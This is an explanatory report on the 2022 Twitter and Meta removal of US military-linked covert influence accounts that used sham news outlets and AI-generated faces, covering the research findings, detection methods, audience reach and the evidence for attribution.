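# The 2022 takedown of US-linked covert influence accounts that used AI-generated faces

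## What did Twitter and Meta remove in the summer of 2022?

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts that spread messages favourable to the United States and its allies to people in the Middle East and Central Asia. Many of the accounts posed as local people or independent news outlets, and some used AI-generated portraits. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, is the fullest public analysis of the accounts and was published on 24 August. By the end of November, the Pentagon had begun a review of its covert online activity, and Meta had linked its part of the network to individuals associated with the US military.

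An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a target audience thinks or does. Its accounts are overt if they state their sponsor and covert if they hide who runs them. Either kind can share accurate news or mislead.

Both platforms removed the accounts for how they operated, not for their opinions. Meta applied its rule against coordinated inauthentic behavior. Its *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) uses that term for campaigns in which people work together to sway public debate for strategic ends and depend on fake accounts to do it. The rule applies regardless of who is responsible or what they post. Twitter applied its policy on "platform manipulation and spam". *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law* (Dang, 2023) says the policy barred people, organisations and governments from practices such as using multiple or fake accounts to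 make content look more popular than it was.

Meta found the part of the network on its platforms during an internal investigation, after its automated systems had already disabled some of the accounts. The network targeted a dozen countries, including Algeria, Somalia and Kazakhstan. When *Unheard Voice* came out, the accounts aimed at Central Asia were still running on Telegram and on the Russian social networks VKontakte and Odnoklassniki.

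### What the researchers received

After the removals, both companies gave part of the data to two outside teams, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika. The Observatory was a university programme, begun in 2019, for research and teaching on the abuse of information technology, especially social media. Graphika is a company that maps online communities for corporations, technology firms, human rights groups and universities. The Intercept's *These Middle Eastern News Sites Are Actually U.S. Government Propaganda Operations* (2026) also describes it as a Pentagon information warfare contractor. That tie would have given Graphika a reason not to publish.

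Twitter shared its data through the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium, which it had launched as a pilot early in 2022. Members received the profiles, posts, images and videos of removed accounts, except for posts that had already been deleted. X, as Twitter has called itself since 2023, states that it neither reviews nor takes part in the members' work. A Twitter spokesperson quoted in CyberScoop's *Researchers unveil details of sprawling pro-Western influence campaigns* likewise called such reports "independent from Twitter".

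Neither company shared the technical evidence behind its decision. Platforms can see IP addresses, login patterns and device information that outsiders cannot, as Renée DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*. DiResta co-wrote the 2022 report as the Observatory's research manager. The two teams could therefore study what the accounts had done, but they could not check the companies' technical grounds for saying where the accounts came from. Twitter gave the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Great Britain. Meta gave only the United States, and in August neither company publicly named an organisation.

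Twitter's dataset contained 299,566 tweets by 146 accounts, posted between March 2012 and February 2022. On 23 August, the day before *Unheard Voice* was published, Twitter added 24 accounts and 103,385 tweets, for a total of 170 accounts and 402,951 tweets. Because the addition came so late, the paper mentions it only in a footnote and keeps the earlier figures. Meta's dataset contained 39 Facebook accounts, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts, active from 2017 to July 2022.

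### Separating overt from covert

DiResta and Perrino (2022) recall in *U.S. Influence Operations* that they at first mistook the data for the remains of an old US military web programme, the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, because some accounts were tied to that programme's abandoned web addresses and declared a military affiliation. The team then noticed a second cluster, whose websites did not disclose a military affiliation. It included fake personas (invented people presented as real users) and sham media outlets (pages or sites posing as independent news organisations).

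The researchers classed each account as overt or covert by reading samples of its posts along with its metadata and profile information. If these were inconclusive, they looked for traces of the account elsewhere online. They then mapped the followers of the covert Twitter accounts and found audiences in Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. A second review of the accounts identified a Central Asian group that did not appear on the map, probably because few people in that region use Twitter.

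The table below lists Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory's counts for each of the four groups. The last two rows compare the sum of those counts with everything the platforms shared before the late addition.

| Group | Twitter accounts | Facebook accounts | Facebook pages | Facebook groups | Instagram accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | 12 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Iran | 21 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
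| Afghanistan | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle East (Iraq, Syria, Lebanon, Yemen) | 30 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Sum of the groups | 69 | 29 | 18 | 1 | 23 |
| Shared by the platforms | 146 | 39 | 16 | 2 | 26 |

The four groups add up to 69 covert accounts among the first 146 Twitter accounts, or 47 per cent. Shelby Grossman, a research scholar at the Observatory, gave a figure of 74 in The Record's *Meta, Twitter took down accounts engaging in pro-U.S. covert influence campaigns*, which would be just over half. Some covert accounts may have fitted none of the four groups, but nobody has explained the gap. The groups also contain two more Facebook pages than Meta's whole dataset. These discrepancies are small compared with the error of describing the report as a study of 146 covert Twitter accounts, which roughly doubles the number.

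*Unheard Voice* leaves the overt accounts aside because its purpose was to examine how operators use deception, and because academics, journalists and federal contract records had already documented the overt programme. The researchers also had limited evidence connecting the overt and covert accounts. They found some shared content and one apparently covert Twitter account that had earlier declared itself part of the US military, but without technical data they would not claim a stronger link. The covert activity itself looked to them like a series of campaigns over almost five years rather than a single operation.

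### The Trans-Regional Web Initiative

The overt half was older, and some of the covert half's fake personas shared links to its websites. In October 2008 US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's special forces, invited bids for "rapid, on-order global dissemination of web-based influence products and tools". General Dynamics Information Technology, a large government contractor, won the work in September 2009. The first year was worth $10,116,177, according to The Register (2009). Two years later a contract notice, U.S. Special Operations Command's *Justification and Approval* (2011), raised the value of the whole contract, which ran to September 2014, to $121 million.

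The money paid for matching social media channels and, by DiResta and Perrino's count, ten regional news sites. These included Central Asia Online, Al-Shorfa, which covered the Middle East, and Mawtani, which concentrated on Iraq. All the sites disclosed their military backing. Kucera, a correspondent for the news site Eurasianet, accused Central Asia Online of "clumsily uncritical" coverage of Uzbekistan's anti-terror operations. In 2011, the site ran a story defending the Uzbek government's record a day before the State Department criticised Uzbekistan over religious freedom.

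Congress objected more to the cost and the lack of coordination. The sites cost up to $22 million a year. In a 2013 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, faulted the military for working too little with the State Department and local embassies (Cary, 2015, *The Pentagon and Independent Media*). State Department officials feared that the sites could unintentionally skew US policy positions. An attempt to end the programme failed in the House in June 2013, but the Senate Armed Services Committee then wrote a ban into the annual defence bill. Section 344 of the resulting law (U.S. Congress, *113th Congress Public Law 66*) barred spending on the initiative in fiscal year 2014, except for up to $2 million to close it or transfer its useful parts to other agencies.

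The ban was narrow. Two months later, Michael Lumpkin, who then ran the Pentagon's policy office, set out its limits in a memo, *Guidance on Geographic Combatant Command Online Influence Activities* (Lumpkin, 2014). He wrote that Special Operations Command should end its central programme, but that the regional commands could keep the sites' names and web addresses if they ran the sites themselves, found their own funding and concentrated on "operational and tactical objectives". In his reading, the law also did not stop commanders from conducting influence work on the internet in general.

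Cary reported that General Dynamics had received $1.86 million to close the sites, and in November 2015 could find none of the eight in that count still online. Between late 2016 and early 2017, a new cluster of sites appeared with largely the same regional focus. Mawtani had become Diyaruna, Al-Shorfa had become Al-Mashareq, and Central Asia Online had split into Caravanserai, Salaam Times and Pakistan Forward. There is good evidence that the new sites continued the old ones. Domain registrations and shared technical infrastructure connect them, and at least eight of the programme's Twitter accounts kept their unique ID numbers under new names.

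These successor sites' accounts fell between overt and covert. The websites named their sponsor, US Central Command (CENTCOM), the military command for the Middle East, Central Asia and parts of South Asia. But this disclosure was usually on an About page, and the sites' profiles on Twitter, Instagram and Telegram had no obvious equivalent. Most readers found the articles through social media posts (DiResta 2026, *Fewer Bots, More Ads*), so they would have had to click through to the website and look for the sponsor's name.

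DiResta and Perrino accept that the websites' disclosures complied with US law. Roy Revie, a University of Bath researcher who studied the original programme, criticised this kind of disclosure in a 2015 analysis quoted by The Intercept. He argued that it let the Defense Department claim full transparency while "putting the onus onto the user" to find out who was speaking. Strictly defined, these accounts were overt because anyone who searched could find the sponsor's name, but someone scrolling through a feed would have seen little difference from a covert account.

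### Why the case stood out

Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory called this the most extensive case of covert pro-Western influence operations on social media that open-source researchers had yet examined. That comparison covers only operations that outsiders had been able to study, and the network was small. Meta's report for the same quarter lists a Russian network with 1,633 accounts and 703 pages on Facebook, compared with 39 accounts and 16 pages for the American one.

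The case ranked first because there were so few others to compare it with. Both teams had spent years studying data that the platforms released after takedowns, but DiResta and Perrino said this was the first dataset they had seen for which Twitter gave the United States and Great Britain as the presumptive origin. *Unheard Voice* describes earlier research as focused overwhelmingly on authoritarian governments such as those of Russia, China and Iran. The Intercept traces the Western media's similar emphasis to the aftermath of the 2016 US election.

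That picture is right about Western operations but a little too simple about the rest. The two teams had also analysed networks from India, Mexico and Nigeria, and Twitter's public archive held 37 datasets from 17 countries by early 2022. Domestic manipulation was common too. ABC News' *Russia focused on US, Ukraine, Africa with coordinated tactics* (2022) reported that two-thirds of the more than 200 networks Meta had disrupted since 2017 addressed audiences in their own country. But researchers had rarely seen a covert campaign that served a Western power's interests abroad. This may be partly because this kind of research depended heavily on what the platforms chose to investigate and release.

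### What became of the data-sharing

The arrangement behind the report lasted about two more months. On 26 October 2022 Twitter released six more datasets to the consortium, and the next day Elon Musk bought the company. By January 2023 nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the consortium had left, former staff told Dang, and the Observatory had heard nothing from it since mid-November. Twitter had been preparing at least a dozen more datasets. *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access* (Golland, Watteler and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider tightening of the company's rules for developers.

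The Observatory shrank soon afterwards. Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported in June 2024 that the Observatory's founding director and research director had left, and that it would do no more research on elections. The Observatory denied that the university had dismantled it under outside pressure. It said its work would continue, with child safety among the priorities, but acknowledged that its founding grants would soon run out. DiResta, whose contract Stanford did not renew, maintains that political pressure shut the Observatory down. Its series of more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations ended in 2024.

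In August 2026, X made its first public takedown announcement in years. It reported about 200,000 suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts, some 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy, but disclosed little else. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Clemson University researcher independently reconstructed some of the activity and found that most of the accounts had no engagement.

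A report like *Unheard Voice* probably could not be produced today, at least not the Twitter half. The 2022 analysis compared Twitter's and Meta's own records of what they had removed, and X, as Twitter is now called, no longer appears to share such records. Outsiders can still piece together public traces, and Meta or another company could still choose to share a dataset.

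## How did the fake accounts work, and who saw them?

Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory treated the four covert groups as separate campaigns, each with its own audience, and found that few users reacted to any group's posts. The Central Asian, Iranian and Afghan campaigns were easy to tell apart, but the Middle East group combined four less distinct clusters of Arabic-language accounts.

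| Campaign | Twitter accounts | Dates | Main language | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Asia | 12 | Accounts created June 2020 to March 2022 | Russian | US aid, Russian "imperialism", China's treatment of Uyghurs |
| Iran | 21 | Tweets mostly November 2020 to March 2022 | Persian | Corruption and poverty, women's rights, the cost of Iran's foreign interventions |
| Afghanistan | 6 | Mostly September 2019 to July 2022, one account from October 2017 | Pashto | Criticism of Iran, the Taliban and Islamic State |
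| Middle East | 30 | Earliest activity in early 2018 | Arabic | Iranian influence in Iraq, Houthi landmines in Yemen, Russia and food shortages |

The accounts posted more when American interests were at stake. The Afghan accounts were busiest around the US agreement with the Taliban in February 2020 and in the months before the US withdrawal in August 2021. The Central Asian campaign peaked at almost 200 posts a day around Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Its accounts had previously written about Russian forces in Syria and Africa. Now they warned readers that their own countries could be next, and one outlet promoted a hashtag meaning "Today Ukraine, tomorrow Central Asia".

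The researchers could not work out the purpose of four Twitter accounts in the Iranian campaign. The accounts supported hardline Iranian policies, praised the late general Qasem Soleimani and attacked some Iranian politicians as too moderate. They tweeted in the same period as the anti-government accounts and used similar tactics, but they never criticised the United States, which a real Iranian hardliner probably would have done.

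### Sham news and scheduled posts

Ten assets in the Central Asian campaign posed as news outlets. "Asset" is the researchers' word for any account, page, group or channel in an operation. Fake personas administered the outlets and shared their posts in other groups on social media.

One of the outlets, Intergazeta, repeatedly copied Russian-language articles from the BBC Russian Service and the independent news site Meduza, sometimes without credit. It often changed a few words, probably to pass the text off as its own. It also assembled articles from passages in English sources, translating them so literally that the Russian did not sound native. One article, about Russian disinformation in China, almost certainly came from the English version of a Ukrainian piece published nine days earlier.

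Dariche News, a Persian-language outlet in the campaign aimed at Iran, described itself as "an independent website and unaffiliated with any group or organization". It openly reposted many of its articles from Radio Farda and VOA Farsi, both funded by the US government, and at least some linked to the original. Readers could find accurate, attributed reporting there and still be deceived about who had chosen it and why.

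Some of the content was much less reliable. On 11 March 2022 an account in the Afghan campaign tweeted that relatives of dead Afghan refugees had reported bodies coming back from Iran with organs missing. The tweet linked to a video on a news site sponsored by CENTCOM. A sister site had published the same allegation a month earlier, based on interviews with an Afghan official and an Afghan nurse. The researchers called the claims unverified.

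Accounts in the Afghan, Central Asian and Middle East campaigns most likely used scheduling software. They posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, when only about one in sixty posts made by hand should fall in that second. The Afghan and Central Asian accounts also tended to leave gaps of roughly 15 or 30 minutes between posts. Newspapers and companies use scheduling software too, so the pattern alone does not prove deception, but it is odd for accounts that claimed to belong to private individuals.

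The operators tried to hide their coordination. Central Asian accounts sometimes waited hours or days before repeating each other's posts. Meta found that when several sham outlets shared the same meme, each added its own logo. At other times the operators were careless. In September 2021, a fake persona and a Facebook page called Here Is Yemen posted the same video with the same caption two minutes apart.

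### Where the faces came from

A stolen photo on a fake profile can be traced to the real person, because a reverse image search may find other copies of it online. One Central Asian persona used a doctored photo of the Puerto Rican actor Valeria Menendez, and another used a picture taken from a dating website. In the Middle East campaign, an Instagram account and a Twitter account showed the same man in a suit holding a water bottle. Reverse image searches found his torso on a 2012 fashion blog. Someone had added a new face and background to the photo.

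A generative adversarial network, or GAN, avoids the problem by generating a new face. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both generated images and real photographs and classifies each as generated or real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, until the generator produces portraits that could pass for photographs. Each new set of random numbers then produces a different face.

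A search engine can't find an earlier copy of a newly generated AI face, because none exists. This is probably why these portraits became popular in disinformation campaigns after 2019, according to *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2024). Operators did not need technical skill, because the website thispersondoesnotexist.com showed a new face every time a visitor refreshed the page. But a search can find other copies if operators reuse a face, as they did with Discoverer, a supposed Iraqi man whose portrait appeared on several accounts.

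Some of the fake accounts in the 2022 network used AI-generated faces, while others used stolen or edited photos. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory describe generated faces only in the Afghan and Middle East campaigns and give no count. Meta said that "some" of the accounts it removed had photos that were probably AI-generated. No published figure shows whether generated faces outnumbered the stolen and edited ones.

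### How the researchers recognised them

In the main test, an analyst makes several profile photos partly transparent and lays them on top of one another. The eyes coincide if the pictures came from StyleGAN2, the GAN behind the website. Its developers trained it on portraits they had aligned so that the eyes, nose and mouth sat in nearly the same place in every picture, and it learned to reproduce that placement. In ordinary profile photos, the eyes don't line up because people hold cameras at different distances and angles.

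Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory laid the portrait of one Afghan persona over two GAN-generated faces from outside the network and found that the eyes lined up. They also looked for blurred backgrounds and for glitches around the teeth, eyes and ears, such as a misshapen ear, which can appear even in a convincing GAN-generated face.

The strength of eye alignment as evidence of a GAN-generated face depends on where the picture came from. In *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) measured how far the eyes in a profile picture were from their usual position in GAN-generated faces. Their cut-off caught 99.4 per cent of the GAN portraits in a set of 1,420 known fake accounts. Among 254,275 randomly chosen Twitter users, it flagged 1,181, but two people who inspected those pictures agreed that at most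 113 were likely GAN faces. Roughly nine in ten of the flagged pictures were therefore probably genuine, or at least not convincing fakes.

Aligned eyes are weak evidence that a random stranger's profile picture is fake. They are much stronger evidence when investigators already know that a network is full of fake personas, as they did in 2022. Glitches also help identify fakes, but a picture without them may still be fake, since Yang and colleagues saw obvious defects in only about 60 per cent of the GAN portraits they examined.

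The test is also easy to defeat. Ricker and colleagues found alignment ineffective on cropped or geometrically transformed pictures, and Yang and colleagues warned that heavy stretching or tilting could hide a face from their method. An operator who knew about the overlay trick could defeat it in an image editor within seconds. Newer generators are a bigger problem because diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, need not put the eyes in a fixed place or make the mistakes typical of GANs.

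### Detection since 2022

Researchers have since moved towards detection software that learns from large collections of examples. *Finding AI-Generated Faces in the Wild* (2023) used 120,000 real LinkedIn profile photos and 105,900 artificial faces from five GANs and five diffusion systems. Developers have to keep retuning these detectors because platforms compress and resize uploaded pictures and often change how they do it, according to *TrueFake* (2025).

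People are poor at spotting GAN faces without training. Gray and colleagues showed volunteers a mix of real portraits and ones generated by StyleGAN3, a successor to StyleGAN2, one at a time. Untrained volunteers recognised only 30 to 31 per cent of the artificial faces, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even "super-recognizers", people with exceptional memories for faces, recognised only 41 per cent. One proposed reason is that GAN faces look unusually average, which makes them seem familiar and therefore real. About five minutes of training on typical glitches improved both groups' performance.

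The newest large test, which used different image generators, gave much better results. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,667 adults with 19 AI models on real portraits and on versions of them made by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. The adults were right 85 per cent of the time on average, ranging from about 88 per cent for people in their twenties to 66 per cent for those in their sixties. People scrolling through Twitter may still be fooled by fake profiles, because they have no particular reason to examine a portrait, whereas the participants had to label every one "real" or "AI" and had practised on four examples with feedback.

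The two best models in the study, both released in July 2026, averaged about 92 per cent. One of them, Claude Fable 5, caught every artificial face in the main run but also labelled 22.7 per cent of the real photos AI-generated. Ricker and colleagues estimated that 0.052 per cent of Twitter profile pictures were AI-generated in March 2023. At that share, a detector with Fable's error rate scanning the whole platform would flag more than 400 genuine pictures for every artificial one. The share may well be higher now, but it would have to be far higher for such a detector to be usable without other evidence.

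GPT-5.6 Sol, the other leading model, labelled none of the 66 real photos as fake in a pilot run at its highest reasoning setting. With so few photos, the test could easily have missed a false alarm rate of a few per cent.

Detection is also less accurate outside curated collections of portraits. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 638 real photographs and 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many in connection with news events. Of the AI images, 37 per cent were classified as real by at least three quarters of the detectors. GPT-5.6 Sol was 69 per cent accurate, though its settings differed from those Kim and colleagues used.

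The model seems to have relied partly on clues around the picture. When Yu and colleagues cut 126 of the AI images out of the posts or collages they had appeared in, its detection rate on them fell from 62 to 34 per cent. Most of these images were not profile photos, so the figures do not apply directly to such photos. But profile photos also lack captions and watermarks, and investigators would still be wise to examine the account as well as the face, as the 2022 team did.

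### How many people saw the posts?

The 2022 data record reactions and followers far better than readers. Graphika and Stanford Internet Observatory found that the average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Because likes and retweets come in whole numbers, at least 51 per cent of the tweets received no likes and at least 98 per cent were never retweeted.

Only 19 per cent of the covert assets had more than 1,000 followers. DiResta and Perrino give a similar figure, "less than one in five", but apply it to the overt and covert accounts together, so it is unclear which set it describes.

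The researchers mapped these followers, starting with 60,798 active Twitter accounts that followed at least one covert account. They kept the 13,946 with the densest connections to one another and sorted them into communities. About 45 per cent belonged to Iranian communities, 21 per cent to Arabic-speaking ones in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, and 11 per cent to a mainly Afghan group. Most of the rest had too little data to classify.

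The Iranian part of the map contained 2,429 accounts that strongly supported the government and 2,415 that strongly opposed it. So the operation had reached beyond people who already agreed with its main message, although the hardliner accounts may have attracted many of the government's supporters. The researchers published no breakdown by account that would show whether they did. About a fifth of the covert Twitter accounts had no followers on the map.

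Some of these followers may have followed the accounts only as a courtesy, without reading their posts. Several accounts in the Iranian campaign promised to follow back anyone who followed them, and many posted poetry or pictures of food between political messages.

Meta counted about 22,000 accounts that followed at least one of the network's Facebook pages, 400 that had joined at least one of its groups and 12,000 that followed at least one of its Instagram accounts. The network spent about $2,500 on Facebook advertising. The Russian network in the same report spent about $105,000 on advertising but had only 4,000 page followers and 1,500 Instagram followers when Meta removed it, although it had been running for only a few months.

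Some of the American network's followers were probably fake, so that comparison overstates its audience. The Central Asian pages each gained up to several thousand followers within weeks of opening, then lost some between June and August 2021. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory suspected that the operators had bought followers and that Facebook had later deleted them.

Only a few posts drew much attention. Ten of the Central Asian campaign's Facebook posts passed 1,000 reactions, and two videos from its outlets drew hundreds of thousands of views there. One video covered Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols, which suited the campaign's message. The other showed an Uzbek farmer growing apricots and watermelons in the desert and had no political content. In the campaign aimed at Iran, a post contrasting women's lives before and after the Islamic Revolution and the Taliban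 takeover received 1,336 likes on a page with 642 followers.

### Did the operation fail?

DiResta and Perrino described a "spray and pray" approach with flimsy personas and no clear strategic value, and judged that its "meager benefits" did not justify the risk to American credibility. In 2026, DiResta wrote that the fake accounts had often been talking to themselves or to almost no one.

The numbers support that verdict if the aim was to build a large following or start conversations, but they are less informative about persuasion. People can believe a post without reacting to it, and an Iranian might have good reason not to publicly like an attack on the Revolutionary Guards, the powerful military force that was the campaign's main target. A post can also be widely seen but get few reactions. DiResta found that posts from a later group of Pentagon-linked sites had reached 67 million views,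 apparently through paid promotion, with little engagement.

*Beyond Disinformation* (2026), a review of research on online manipulation, argues that coordinated accounts can also distort how popular an opinion appears, even if no single message convinces anyone. A few dozen accounts with so little engagement seem unlikely to have done this across a whole country, though they might have done it within a small online group.

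Some material spread further than the engagement figures suggest, because likes on the original posts don't capture its reuse by news outlets. The Central Asian accounts promoted at least four petitions and were often the first to share them on Facebook. Radio Liberty, a US-funded broadcaster, then shared one of the petitions in four articles on its Kazakh website. The researchers could not establish whether the operators had written the petitions. Even the Russian state outlet Sputnik embedded an Instagram post from Dariche News in one of its Persian articles.

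The data also include only accounts that the platforms caught. Some personas may have been convincing enough to win large audiences and escape detection, in which case the averages understate what the operators achieved. But popular accounts also attract more scrutiny, so the averages could equally overstate it. The researchers did not survey the target audiences, so they have no direct measure of whether anyone's opinion changed.

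The stronger argument against the fake accounts is that the overt activity, in DiResta and Perrino's view, performed slightly better overall. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data publicly declared a connection to the US military. Central Asia Online, one of the earlier openly sponsored sites, reportedly had 85,000 unique visitors a month in 2011.

The comparison is imperfect because the overt accounts may have had longer to collect followers. Twitter's data begin in March 2012, more than five years before the first covert account started tweeting. But the case for fake personas depends on the assumption that people would reject the same message if they knew it came from the US military, and that knowledge had not deterred the followers of the two overt accounts.

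## How strong is the evidence that the US military ran the accounts?

The evidence is strong that the US military ran some of the covert accounts, and weaker that it ran all of them. The best evidence emerged after the takedowns, from Meta's investigation and internal Twitter documents. But journalists have publicly matched only one of the accounts to a list that CENTCOM drew up.

In August 2022 the platforms named only countries of origin. Both named the United States, and Twitter also named Great Britain. An American origin could have meant a military command, an intelligence agency, a contractor or a private group. Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory described the covert campaigns as "of unclear origin" and did not attribute them to anyone.

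### The clues in the 2022 data

Some of the fake personas shared links to news sites that CENTCOM openly sponsored. One Twitter account, supposedly run by an Iranian living in "Cambridge", linked to two of these sites in 2020 and 2021, Al-Mashareq 25 times and Diyaruna 26 times. All but one of the recommended links on Stengazeta, a sham outlet in the Central Asian campaign, led to Caravanserai, another CENTCOM site. Dariche News published at least 50 articles that mentioned CENTCOM.

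Anyone can share a public link, and a genuine opponent of the Iranian government might well have liked Al-Mashareq. It seems less likely that an independent Central Asian outlet would send its readers almost exclusively to a US military website. Still, the links are better evidence of what the operators wanted to promote than of who employed them. DiResta and Perrino noted that the covert accounts appeared at nearly the same time as the relaunched CENTCOM sites, but said they had no evidence that the same people ran both.

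Discoverer, the supposed Iraqi man with the AI-generated portrait, is a much better clue. The Twitter account dates from November 2016. Archived copies from before May 2021 show a different picture, the location "Florida, USA" and a description of the account as "belonging to the U.S. Central Command", which has its headquarters in Florida. The account criticised Iran's allies in Iraq and posted statements it attributed to the US embassy in Baghdad. Later it dropped the affiliation, adopted the AI-generated face and claimed to be "always in the service of Iraqis and Arabs". A Facebook page with the same name and face followed in November 2021.

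The old description doesn't prove that CENTCOM ran the account, because people can write anything in a Twitter profile. Two other explanations are possible, though not very plausible. A hoaxer could have invented the connection, but would have had to impersonate a US military command in public for years. The account could also have changed hands before its profile picture changed, but the new owner would have had to share the old one's hostility to Iran. Even if CENTCOM did run Discoverer, the shared face directly connects only four assets: the Twitter account, the Facebook page, a Facebook profile and an Instagram account.

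The posting hours are weaker evidence than they seem. Posting in all four campaigns usually peaked between 12:00 and 18:00 GMT. The table converts that period into local time, using the time-zone rules in force in 2022.

| Place | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| US East Coast | 8 am to 2 pm | 7 am to 1 pm |
| United Kingdom | 1 pm to 7 pm | Noon to 6 pm |
| Iran | 4:30 pm to 10:30 pm | 3:30 pm to 9:30 pm |
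| Most of Kazakhstan | 6 pm to midnight | 6 pm to midnight |

Meta later said that the network posted mainly during US East Coast business hours rather than during working hours in the countries it targeted. This timing is consistent with Americans posting from an office, but anyone trying to reach Iranians or Kazakhs after work would have chosen much the same hours, wherever they were. The operators also seem to have used scheduling software, so nobody needed to be at a desk when a post appeared.

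The American network's posting hours could reflect either its operators or its audience, so they are weaker evidence of who ran it than the hours of a Chinese network in the same Meta report. The Chinese network's operators posted during the working day in China, when their American and Czech audiences would typically have been asleep. That was a poor time to reach readers, so it probably reflects the operators' own schedule.

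The overlap in posting times favours the office explanation. Iraq is three hours behind most of Kazakhstan, so campaigns timed for local evenings should have peaked at different times. However, a six-hour window is wide enough to hide much of that difference.

### Unnamed officials and a careful spokesman

On 19 September 2022 the Washington Post's Ellen Nakashima reported that the Pentagon was reviewing its clandestine online operations. According to DiResta and Perrino, her article said that Facebook and Twitter had contacted the Pentagon about fake accounts they believed were linked to the military. Two anonymous officials told her that CENTCOM was among the commands facing scrutiny.

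One of the Post's sources went further and attributed some of the campaign to CENTCOM, according to The Record's *Facebook attributes fake social media campaign targeting Middle East to US military*. The source said it mostly involved anti-Russian propaganda from that summer. Many of the posts warned Central Asian countries that the war in Ukraine could spill over to them, which closely matches the Central Asian campaign in the platforms' data.

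A command can face scrutiny without being responsible, and other outlets summarized the Post's article cautiously. The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare* called the accounts "likely tied" to the military. It also reported that the White House, the State Department and some people in the Defense Department had objected to the Pentagon's tactics, so the Post's sources may have favored one side in an internal dispute. But officials seldom have a reason to invent a story that embarrasses their own government.

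The Pentagon's spokesman, Pat Ryder, confirmed the review the next day but neither confirmed nor denied that the military had run the accounts. AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022) reports that Ryder said the information still needed to be reviewed and warned against assuming that the Defense Department was responsible, which left open the possibility that another government agency was. He also defended military psychological operations in general as "an aspect of warfare as old as warfare itself". His reply is weak evidence either way, since a military might well respond like this whether or not it had run a particular clandestine operation.

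### What Meta's wording left out

On 22 November 2022 Meta became the first of the two platforms to publicly connect the network to the military, writing that its investigation had "found links to individuals associated with the US military". Lyngaas (2022), in *Fake Facebook and Instagram accounts promoting US interests*, noted that Meta had not linked the activity to a particular command. Meta also did not name a contractor or say that anyone had ordered the operation.

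The phrase is vague in other ways too. "Individuals associated with" the military could mean serving soldiers, civilian staff, contractors' employees or perhaps veterans. "Links" could mean that these people ran the accounts or had some connection to whoever did.

Meta was more specific about the Russian network in the same report, naming two Russian companies, Structura National Technologies and Social Design Agency, in an update on 15 December (Meta, 2022). Meta may have lacked equally good evidence about an American organisation, or it may have decided not to name one.

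Some headlines went further than Meta's own sentence. The headline of VOA's *Meta Report* put the US military "behind" the campaign, even though VOA is funded by the US government. CyberScoop's *Meta confirms U.S. military involvement in sprawling phony social media operation* was more cautious, referring only to "involvement".

Meta's statement still deserves a lot of weight. It had the technical data and, as an American company, had little to gain from implicating the US military. The Defense Department said it was aware of the report and had no further comment. CENTCOM declined to comment.

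### The records inside Twitter

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company let a small group of writers request its internal records. One of them, Lee Fang, published the investigation *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign* in The Intercept in December 2022. It describes an email that a CENTCOM official sent to Twitter on 26 July 2017. The official attached a list of 52 accounts and asked Twitter to exempt from its spam controls the Arabic-language accounts that "we use to amplify certain messages." Twitter employees applied the exemption the same day.

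The list included @mktashif, the Twitter account that later became Discoverer. CENTCOM had therefore claimed the account in writing years before the account had a fake face, which is strong evidence against the hoax theory. Someone else could have taken it over afterwards, but there is no sign that anyone did.

The official had promised that all the accounts would be openly attributed to the US government. Fang found that several later removed this attribution and posed as ordinary users. One of them, @althughur, replaced its CENTCOM affiliation with an Arabic phrase meaning "Euphrates pulse". Discoverer was therefore one of several CENTCOM accounts that changed how they presented themselves.

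In May 2020 a Twitter vice president sent a Pentagon lawyer two lists of accounts, one that the military had already supplied and another of associated accounts that Twitter had found itself. The vice president warned that accounts on the second list "may violate our Rules".

That summer the Pentagon's lawyers invited Twitter and Facebook executives to classified briefings. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of trust and safety, told colleagues that, according to Facebook, the Pentagon had "a strong desire to work with us to remove the activity" but would now discuss details only in a classified setting. The offer to help remove the accounts suggests that the Pentagon had some control over them, though Roth's information was secondhand. Jim Baker, Twitter's deputy general counsel, thought the Pentagon had used "poor tradecraft" and probably wanted to keep the public from connecting it to the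 accounts.

These emails are good evidence about CENTCOM, but they cover only part of the 2022 case. The 2017 request concerned Arabic-language accounts, so it provides little evidence about the campaigns in Russian, Persian and Pashto. Discoverer is the only account that Fang identifies both on CENTCOM's list and in the researchers' report. A lawyer ran the searches for Fang over three days and may have missed relevant documents.

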